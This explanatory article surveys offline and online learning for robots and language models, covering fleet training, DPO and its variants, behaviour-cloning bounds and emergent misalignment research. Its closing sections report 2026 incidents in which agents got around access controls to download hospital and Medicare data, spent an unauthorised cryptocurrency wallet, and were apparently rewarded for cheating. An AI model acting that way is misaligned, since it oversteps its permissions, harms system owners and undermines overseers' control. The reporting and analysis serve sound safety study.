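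The fleet method keeps training the policy while the robots work, rather than freezing it between rounds, and regularly sends them updated versions. It imitates only successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the method takes roughly the three seconds before the failure, searches the successful attempts for similar moments, and trains on those more often. With 16 robots packaging phones, removing this search reduced the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

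The comparison doesn't show that continuous updating is better than frozen rounds, because the two methods used very different amounts of data. In one day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, while the RECAP baseline for phone packaging had 458 new attempts and 978 from earlier training. With eight robots, the fleet method scored 70.8% on that task, below both RECAP and the starting policy. More frequent updates did not always help. With 16 robots, the success rate was 75.0% with a new policy every 100 training steps and 86.7% with one every 500.

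Operators labelled the outcomes, reset the scenes and watched for danger during the 96-robot run, but they did not correct the robots' actions. The fleet method therefore needs less skilled supervision than RECAP, though people still have to be present. The researchers logged 30 technical faults on 22 robots, such as network failures and flat batteries. This count doesn't measure how often the robots damaged anything.

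### Causing failures to record recoveries

A robot that rarely fails will record few examples of how to recover. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) create such examples deliberately in *RePO-VLA*. Operators steer a real robot into trouble, such as an object partly slipping from its grip, and then steer it back by remote control. In simulation, a program closes the gripper too early, opens it during a lift or shifts its aim, and a planner with full information about the scene repairs the mistake. Liufu and colleagues injected 16,912 errors this way and kept 6,392 verified recoveries. They also had the planner repair a trained policy's own failures, so the data covers mistakes the policy tends to make.

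In a recovery episode, the actions that lead into trouble have a value of 0 and the actions that lead out of it have a value of 1. The policy trains with this value as an input, and this input is always set to 1 when the policy controls the robot. Liufu and colleagues tested this method, RePO-VLA, on pouring water and folding a towel while a person disturbed the robot, for example by moving the object. Over 20 attempts, the base model succeeded 20% of the time. RePO-VLA succeeded 30% of the time with 50 recovery episodes per task, 65% with 100 and 75% with 200.

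The extra data were useful only with the value labels. On the towel task under disturbance, a policy trained on the data with labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% without them. The exact labelling scheme seems to matter less. With RECAP's offline labelling and 100 recovery episodes per task, the success rate was 60%, compared with 65% for RePO-VLA, a difference of one attempt in 20.

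As with the failure-aware method, some of the risk moves to data collection. Someone also has to anticipate what might go wrong. Liufu and colleagues claim recovery only from the kinds of failure they studied, which do not include tool misuse or major perception errors.

### A second round in a simulated city

None of these real-robot experiments measured collisions, but a simulated one did. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates a city in which pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while an agent takes a fixed three seconds to decide what to do. A planner with access to the simulator's hidden state made 105 training trips, trying to avoid collisions. Xu and colleagues trained a policy offline on these trips, using an objective like IQL's with CQL's penalty added. They then ran this policy for 120 trips and trained a new one on both sets of trips. The table shows the results of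 32 test trips on maps that were not in any policy's training data.

| Policy | Success | Collisions per 100 m | Vehicle collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the planner | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Offline learning from the planner's trips | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Offline learning with the first policy's trips added | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

The imitation policy in the table draws each action at random from its learned probabilities. When it always took the most probable action, it sometimes waited at a crossing forever, and its success rate fell to 34.4%.

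The final policy had 70% fewer collisions per 100 metres than the imitation policy, but just as many with vehicles. A vehicle collision ends the trip, so the last column corresponds to 4, 7 and 4 of the 32 trips, which are all the failed trips in the table. These numbers are too small to show that the first offline policy was worse than the others, but they do show that total collisions can fall greatly without a fall in the most serious kind.

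The second round would also have been dangerous on a real street. If the first offline policy had collided with vehicles as often on the training maps as it did in the test, its 120 trips would have included about 26 such collisions. Xu and colleagues suspect that these trips helped because they contained situations the planner rarely got into. But the trips also doubled the training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

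### What freezing the policy changes

A frozen policy is easier to inspect. Engineers can test it before release and restore the previous version if it does badly. All the attempts recorded in a round also come from the same policy, so engineers can use them all to estimate its success rate. If the policy kept changing, the attempts would come from a mixture of versions, most of them no longer in use.

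Freezing does not make the policy safer while it runs. Suppose a new policy breaks a glass on 1% of its attempts. In a round of 960 attempts, the size of RECAP's rounds for boxes, it will break about ten, because it can't learn from the first one until the round is over. A policy that trained continuously might stop after two or three, but it might also start breaking other things. RECAP's box-assembly robots had a milder version of this problem. After the first round, their success rate rose but their throughput fell, so they collected the second round's data with a slower policy.

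Each round also ends with the deployment of an untried policy. This policy has to extrapolate less than one trained on a single old log, because its data include the states its predecessor reached, but retraining may still lead it to new states. The number of deployments shows how often an untried policy is put to use, but not how much each policy does before it is replaced. A project can halve its deployments by making each one twice as long, but the number of risky attempts stays the same.

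In the experiments with real robots, much of the protection against harm came from the setting. The robots handled laundry, cardboard and phones while people watched, and an operator could take over during RECAP's rounds. A delivery robot working beside a canal would have less of this protection.

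## Training language models on fixed preference data

Language models learn mostly from fixed data, so the methods and problems of offline learning also apply to them. However, exploration is usually less dangerous when a model only writes text that nobody outside the laboratory reads.

### Prompts as states and responses as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. Because this transition involves no randomness, theorists often treat the whole response as one action. Each prompt then requires a single decision, so errors can't grow through repeated Bellman backups. Extrapolation error remains, because a log holds only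 a few of the possible responses to each prompt.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text, which is behaviour cloning of everyone who wrote that text. Supervised fine-tuning clones a smaller log of prompts with good responses. Neither stage uses rewards. Those come from preference data, in which each entry holds a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that

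probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, raters choose A 73% of the time. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change this percentage, so the data only provide information about differences in reward between responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these comparisons. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm maximises

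average score − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. RLHF is partly online, because the policy generates new responses during training, and partly offline, because the human judgements are fixed. The reward model serves much the same purpose as the learned simulator in MOPO, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors in the same way.

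### Direct preference optimisation and a missing response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model and no new responses. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

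r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)))

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is purely offline, because both responses come from the log.

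Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and raters preferred A to B but never saw C. The table shows the DPO loss with β = 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 |
| First | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.489 |

Both trained policies make A a hundred times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But the first outputs C about 90% of the time, and C could be an insult or nonsense. Without the shared constant, the DPO formula for the reward gives C 0.10 and A −0.12 under the first policy, so C in effect has the highest reward even though nobody rated it.

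How a real network generalises determines which of these policies it ends up near, and sometimes it generalises well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the features of a middle response are halfway between those of two others. If raters prefer the middle response to the first, a linear model scores the third higher still. If all three start out equally likely and the new policy makes each three times as likely as the one before, their probabilities become 8%, 23% and 69%. The two logged responses, the first and the middle one, have both become less likely, which is right if rewards are linear in the features and wrong otherwise.

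### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model's responses get worse while its training objective keeps improving. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because the problem is a lack of data on what would have happened with other responses. In the example, more comparisons of A with B would reveal nothing about C.

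A held-out set of comparisons has the same gap. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models with DPO and measured how often a judge preferred their responses to those of the initial model. This win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The version with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one.

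The direct alignment loss is meant to keep the policy near the reference, but this works only at first. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expands the loss around the starting point and finds a squared term that acts like a KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy. With logged responses, the term acts this way only while the policy stays close to the reference. Further away, it lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, and responses outside the data become more likely.

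To address this, Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the reference was. These weights multiply over tokens, as they do over a courier's turns. If every token in a 200-token response is 5% more likely than before, the response gets a weight of about 17,000, so they cap the weights. They found less over-optimisation than with plain DPO, especially at low β. However, weighting cannot add comparisons involving C if the log has none.

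### Online and offline training on the same judgements

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether training on its own responses helps a model. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline learner trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online learner, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge responses that the policy wrote during training. Neither learner received any further labels from the golden model.

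Both learners used the same loss, which resembles DPO's but moves the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit. Tang and colleagues compared win rates, judged by the golden model, at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. For both learners, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. The online learner generally did better at the same divergence and had a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner.

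They then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every response from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline learner on them. This barely helped, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations. In their original order, the pairs reproduce the online run exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data only have to come from roughly the current policy.
- **Quality.** Pairs written by the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, produced an offline policy only slightly better than the starting one.
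- **Contrast.** Pairing responses from an early and a late online policy did not help either. It helped more to take at least one response in each pair from the starting policy.
- **The loss function.** When both learners simply cloned the better response in each pair, a gap remained on most datasets. Shuffled online data now closed it, so coverage mattered more with this loss.
- **Model size.** The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

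The coverage result resembles the experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues in which a passive robot learned poorly from an active robot's experience. The coverage result is more surprising because its setup has no Bellman backups and gives the online learner no new information about the golden model's preferences.

Offline training improved what it directly optimised, which was telling better responses from worse ones. Tang and colleagues used each policy to predict which response in a logged pair was better. The offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and the online policies around 50% or just below, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, more accurate classification was not associated with better responses. The three-response example shows how this can happen, since both trained policies classify A against B correctly but one of them mostly outputs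 C. In the experiments, the preferred responses in the log also became less likely during training, most of all with offline learning.

The experiments used policies that were small by current standards and another model in place of human raters. A fixed log may still be useful despite these results, because a team can keep adding new pairs from its latest model. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm with regularly updated data is effectively online, much like robots trained in rounds.

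### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the gap. They prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Their proof that DPO can fail also uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose that the reference policy never outputs C and that the DPO policy's implied rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.05. The difference between the two rewards is still correct. But with β = 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are each e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 times what they should be, and the missing 39% goes to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

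RLHF would penalize the two policies differently because it calculates its penalty on each policy's own responses. Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally between A and B. The first policy in the table then has a KL divergence of 12.2 and the second has one of 0.64, so with β = 0.1 their penalties are 1.2 and 0.06, although their DPO losses are equal. If the reward model greatly overrates C, its score could outweigh this penalty, so the theorem assumes that the scores are bounded, which engineers can enforce by clipping them.

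Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds this KL penalty to DPO. The policy has to generate new responses, but nobody has to rate them. On a summarisation task, HyPO raised the win rate of a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The published win rates for full RLHF were still higher.

Later work qualifies the contrast between the two methods. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO are equivalent when both are solved exactly and DPO searches only policies that correspond to an allowed reward function. In the example from Song and colleagues, bounded rewards would exclude the policy that outputs C, because no finite reward can give a positive probability to a response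 the reference never produces. The theorems are therefore compatible, but ordinary DPO training doesn't enforce that restriction.

Another problem arises even without missing responses. DPO and similar losses apply the same β to every prompt. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if such a loss improves a model on prompts it handles badly, it must also move the model away from the ideal on prompts it already handles perfectly. Suppose that raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and that the reference model and the ideal policy both output them in those proportions. With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the trained model outputs A 99% of the time.

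### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A KL penalty is weak where the data are thin, because it grows only with the logarithm of π / π_ref. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. If the reference gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.5, the ratio is 500 and its logarithm is 6.2. The average ratio over the policy's responses is a form of concentrability coefficient, so the penalty measures how poorly the data cover those responses.

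χPO modifies DPO by replacing the function log z with z + log z, where z = π / π_ref, and clipping the resulting difference between the two responses. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. χPO adds a chi-squared penalty, which lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 22,026 and 11.

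In an example from Huang and colleagues, half of the reference policy's output is a safe response worth 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of logged pairs. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. All other output is worth 0. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the log. If the learner then guesses wrong, DPO with β = 0.1 outputs the worthless rare response 60% of the time and the safe one 40%. With the same β, χPO outputs the worthless rare response 3% of the time and the safe one 93%. A larger β would make DPO more cautious, but Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β works well in a more elaborate version of the problem.

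χPO's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. For any comparison policy with coefficient C, the loss in average reward is at most about

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

where M is the number of candidate policies and V bounds the differences between their implied rewards. The exponential term comes from the Bradley–Terry model: when one response nearly always wins, it takes many comparisons to measure by how much. The bound also assumes that the candidates include the ideal penalised policy and that the user has tuned β to C, which is normally unknown. Without this tuning, the loss grows with C instead of √C.

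In a test on summarisation with a model of one billion parameters, Huang and colleagues obtained these win rates in per cent.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual settings, shown in the first row, the two methods perform about equally. A badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage to χPO, which matters to someone who can't test many versions. Its win rate still fell to 48.0% after four passes at the higher β.

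### PEPO: agreement between several models

χPO assumes that the reference policy wrote the logged responses. In practice, developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain. The chi-squared penalty then measures distance from the wrong policy. In a small test by Barla and colleagues, the best of three actions made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference. χPO treated this action as uncertain and chose a worse one.

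Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) is an alternative that can be used without knowing who wrote the data. It divides the pairs into L separate subsets and trains a model on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. The models share one frozen network and differ only in small added components, which saves memory. After a correction that puts the models on the same scale, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability any model assigns to it, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1.

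If the two models were the trained policies in the first table, and no correction were needed, the lower of their two probabilities would be 0.1 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.0001 for C. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 98.9%, 1.0% and 0.1%. C ends up with very little probability, even though the first model favors it, because the second model gives it a low probability. As with an ensemble of critics, taking the minimum would not help if both models overrated C.

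To sample exactly from this combination, PEPO draws a response from one model and accepts it with probability equal to the combined value divided by that model's probability for the response. In the example, this takes about ten draws on average. The large experiments use a faster approximation that combines the models one token at a time.

PEPO's guarantee also needs only single-policy coverage, but it applies to finite tables of prompts and responses. The number of pairs required grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, and the theorem would require more than 750 models even for a single prompt, while the experiments used two or three. The proof explains why agreement between models can protect against sparse data, but the guarantee doesn't extend to any real language model.

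Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a cloning term. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had win rates against the initial model of 76.1% with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus the cloning term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These results come from each method's best training pass, which a user would have to identify by testing, but PEPO's win rates leveled off while DPO's fell. Splitting the data into too many subsets made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each subset had less data to learn from. PEPO is also slower than DPO at writing responses, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

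None of these penalties corrects wrong labels on common responses. Chen and colleagues therefore combine pessimism with an estimate of the error in each label. They also penalize length, since models trained on preferences tend to write too much. For online training, they reverse the sign of the pessimistic term so that the model tries unfamiliar responses.

### Dialogue over several turns

Treating a response as a single decision doesn't suit conversations in which an early question helps later. A tutor's question may bring no immediate reward but reveal what the student has misunderstood. The student's reply is uncertain and becomes part of the next state. In 2022, Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning, which applies IQL to recorded conversations, treating each token as an action and learning values from the data. To generate text, it starts from a cloned model's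 probabilities and raises those of tokens with a high advantage. This can combine good parts of different conversations, provided that the log shows how people reply.

### Writing for a grader and acting on the world

If learners do better when trained on their own actions, that is a problem for robots, because collecting such data can cause accidents. A language model can often collect it safely. During RLHF, the policy explores in a closed setting. It writes a response, the reward model returns a score, and the software can then delete the text. If the response contains dangerous medical advice, no patient receives it. Zhao and colleagues note that many recent systems combine offline stages with this kind of on-policy training. For mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace the reward model.

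Other kinds of on-policy training expose people to the model's output. Human raters have to read whatever the model writes, and when a company collects ratings from its users, the model may give them bad advice before they can rate it. If the model writes commands that a computer executes, the effects depend on how well engineers have isolated that computer.

A closed setting also can't supply knowledge that the grader lacks. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the smaller preference model became less accurate during online training, as the policy's responses moved away from the logged ones. Raters could label some of the new responses before any user sees them, which would supply some of the missing knowledge at little risk. But raters who can judge whether medical advice looks sound still can't observe what happens to a patient who follows it.

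## What language models trained on static data do once deployed

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out the commands it writes, such as to run a program or open a web page, and returns the results as text. Training on static data avoids the need to try actions in order to update the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the deployed agent can still explore within a task by trying actions to find out what works.

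### Exploring with frozen weights

Even with a frozen policy, the delivery robot can respond to a locked north gate by trying the south one, provided its state includes everything that has happened on the trip. Its weights haven't changed, but it has tried an action with an uncertain result and used what it found. A language model agent works the same way, because each command and its result are added to the text the model reads before choosing the next command. Imitation alone can teach this behaviour, since the training text includes people's records of trial and error, such as programmers' accounts of tracking down a bug. But unless the software saves a record, the model starts the next session without what it learned and may repeat a harmful attempt.

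Exploration of this kind is often necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) presents three simulated medical tasks in which an agent requests findings one at a time, with a penalty of 0.03 per request, and then commits to an action. In the diagnostic task, the ideal policy makes 3.9 requests on average and scores 0.161 more than the best policy that treats every patient alike. These requests are harmless because a simulator looks up the answers, but an agent that tests a command on a company's database may damage the data before it learns anything.

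Long tasks also give rare mistakes more chances to occur. If one action in 10,000 does harm and a task takes 500 actions, about 5% of tasks will include a harmful action.

### How copying errors add up over a long task

The worst-case bound for imitation, H²ε mistakes over H steps, comes from a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. A language model agent might enter an unfamiliar state, and so make further mistakes, when its transcript contains its own earlier mistake, because a competent person's records rarely include such mistakes.

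Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can do better if it minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the logged actions. Language models normally train on this loss. The classic argument starts from an average error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a trip. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, that chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, with no factor of H. A departure costs at most R, the largest possible total reward, so with probability at least 1 − δ

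loss ≤ 8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

where M is the number of candidate policies. Suppose each step earns up to 1 point, so that R = H, and there are 12 million candidate policies. For 95% confidence, the logarithm is then about 20. The table shows how many demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, ignoring constants in the classic bound.

| Steps in the task | Classic bound | Log-loss bound |
|---|---|---|
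| 100 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 16,000 |

The better rate depends on three conditions. First, the candidate policies must include the expert's, which fails if the expert relied on something missing from the log. Second, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. Otherwise ln M can grow with H, which brings back the quadratic rate. Third, the expert must always make the same choice in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss can again grow with H² in the worst case, even if the learner can practise and ask the expert for corrections. This third condition matters for language models because people respond to the same request in different ways.

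In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that cloning did not lose a larger share of the reward on longer tasks. Results for simple text generation were similar but less clear-cut. So an imitator does not necessarily fail just because a task is long. However, the guarantee compares the imitator with the expert only on the kind of task the expert demonstrated, and users give agents many tasks that nobody demonstrated.

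### Harmful behaviour from narrow data

A model that imitates its data accurately can still be harmful if the data are harmful, and the harm can spread beyond the subject of the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Like the inflated Q-values of unseen actions, it is a form of extrapolation from a fixed dataset, but the errors are in the model's answers rather than in value estimates.

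Later experiments reproduced the effect in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 27.7% over three training runs (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 34.6%).

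The persona study also tested a possible cause. When the researchers removed a small set of directions from the model's internal signals throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers. When they added those directions to the original model without fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers, and more of them as the signal grew stronger. This suggests that the original model could already represent a harmful character and that the narrow data brought it out.

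Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in response length explained much of the apparent cure when a misaligned model was trained on a few good examples and seemed to improve almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned again. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the harm varies by question and that a model's internal signals before fine-tuning can help predict where it will appear.

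The published rates are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changes the rate substantially. It introduces a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one, which helps separate misalignment from general damage to the model. The experiments support the finding that narrow data can cause broad harm, but they don't establish a typical rate. They also used deliberately bad data, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect.

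Omissions from a dataset can also cause harm. Murphy and Saenz trained a small medical language model on diagnostic demonstrations that included too few emergencies. Training raised its average score from 0.251 to 0.337, but it scored −0.285 on high-risk cases. The model never chose emergency treatment when they removed every high-risk example, and chose it in 21% of sampled attempts when they kept 30% of those examples. Further training through live interaction with the simulator did not reliably fix this problem.

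### Static and on-policy training compared

Leading agents also learn from their own attempts, through the on-policy training that Zhao and colleagues describe, so their behaviour does not show the effects of static training alone. According to Murphy and Saenz, the dominant reinforcement learning method for search, coding and tool-using agents rewards only the final outcome.

Murphy and Saenz compared the stages directly in a task where a model decides whether to renew a prescription. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of a careful procedure, then trained it further with on-policy reinforcement learning. One version rewarded only the outcome, and another also rewarded questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient.

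| Training | Average score | High-risk score | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Demonstrations | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Demonstrations, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Demonstrations, then outcome reward with question credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

On-policy training raised the average score but made the agent worse on high-risk cases, where mistakes matter most. The agent asked fewer questions, which reduced the penalty for asking and did little harm on ordinary cases. It is uncertain how much worse the agent became on high-risk cases, because there were only seven of them and one training run per method. Question credit worked better in the diagnostic task. Over three runs, the share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts did about as well as the ideal policy rose from 38% to 67% with this method.

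On-policy training may have a safety advantage too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 chat models with a reward based on simulated users' satisfaction. Half the users preferred short-sighted responses, such as encouragement to start smoking. On-policy training can only reinforce responses that the model writes, whereas a static log can contain a harmful reply any number of times, however unlikely the model is to write it. Each run sampled 3,000 responses, so a harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 would have only about a 26% chance of appearing at all.

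The experiments partly support this idea. In a simulated therapy task, two models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, although chat models of the same size did little or no harm. But the protection depended on the task. Larger models gave less harmful advice when the prompt described the chatbot as a therapist, and more when it described a general assistant. Testing a model before training didn't reveal the problem. Three models started with no tendency to exploit the vulnerable users, yet one later became worse than two smaller models. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with on-policy learning, so the contrast with static data rests mainly on their reasoning about what each method can reinforce.

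Other results are mixed. *Bait* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning with a deliberately harmful reward damaged a model's safety more than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. It could also leave the model's abilities intact, making the model more dangerous. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which aimed to make a small agent safer, reinforcement learning alone preserved more of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks than static fine-tuning did, but it scored lower on overall safety. The choice between static and on-policy training seems to matter less than what the examples or rewards encourage, at least in these small models.

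### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or took actions that their developers had not authorised. Most occurred in May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site blocked its first request, but the model got around the access controls. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used its money to complete a task.

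The Australian government disclosed a similar case in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent went beyond the public pages of a Medicare statistics portal and accessed both public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. According to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026), the deputy prime minister said the agent gained unauthorised access after the site denied it information. OpenAI notified the government on September 10. Coker dates the breach to June, while ABC News cites the prime minister as dating it to July 18.

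In the hospital-data and Medicare cases, the agent tried another approach when it was blocked, which is exploration within a task. But the cases don't show that static data caused this behaviour. An automated grader had marked some of the hospital-data agent's responses correct, and on-policy training can reinforce whatever a grader accepts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argued that before another breach, training had probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating successfully.

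Some of these incidents happened before deployment. OpenAI responded in part by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which implies that some had been able to reach it. If a model can act on outside systems while it trains, the people who run those systems bear the risk of its exploration.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes most of them occurred during real use, and the catalogue leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Twenty-one of the incidents come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models. Because these numbers depend on what companies choose to publish, they can't show which company's agents are safest. They also don't provide a rate, because nobody has published the number of comparable sessions without an incident.

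Developers can also check an agent's actions while it runs. OpenAI replayed some internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that could pause the session and alert the user. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity.

### What a language model already knows about danger

A language model has learned from text about drowning, drug overdoses and deleted files, so it can often recognise a dangerous action without trying it, whereas an epsilon-greedy robot has to fall into water to learn that it is dangerous. This is a strong argument for static training, because the text records what people learned from their own accidents and experiments. A language model can also supply warnings that are missing from a log without accidents, as the one in PROCO did for simulated robots.

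A model can have information about a danger and still not avoid it. In the hospital-data case, the model's written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether its actions were ethical, but it went ahead. A capable agent can also pursue a harmful plan for much longer than a random explorer would, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016.

General knowledge is also less useful when the danger depends on local facts. Pretraining can teach a model that it shouldn't spend other people's money, but not who owns a particular wallet. In the cryptocurrency case, the model treated the funds as "effectively abandoned" in its reasoning. It could have explored much more safely by asking the testers for permission. But the prescription experiment suggests that training an agent to finish tasks efficiently can also teach it to ask fewer questions.
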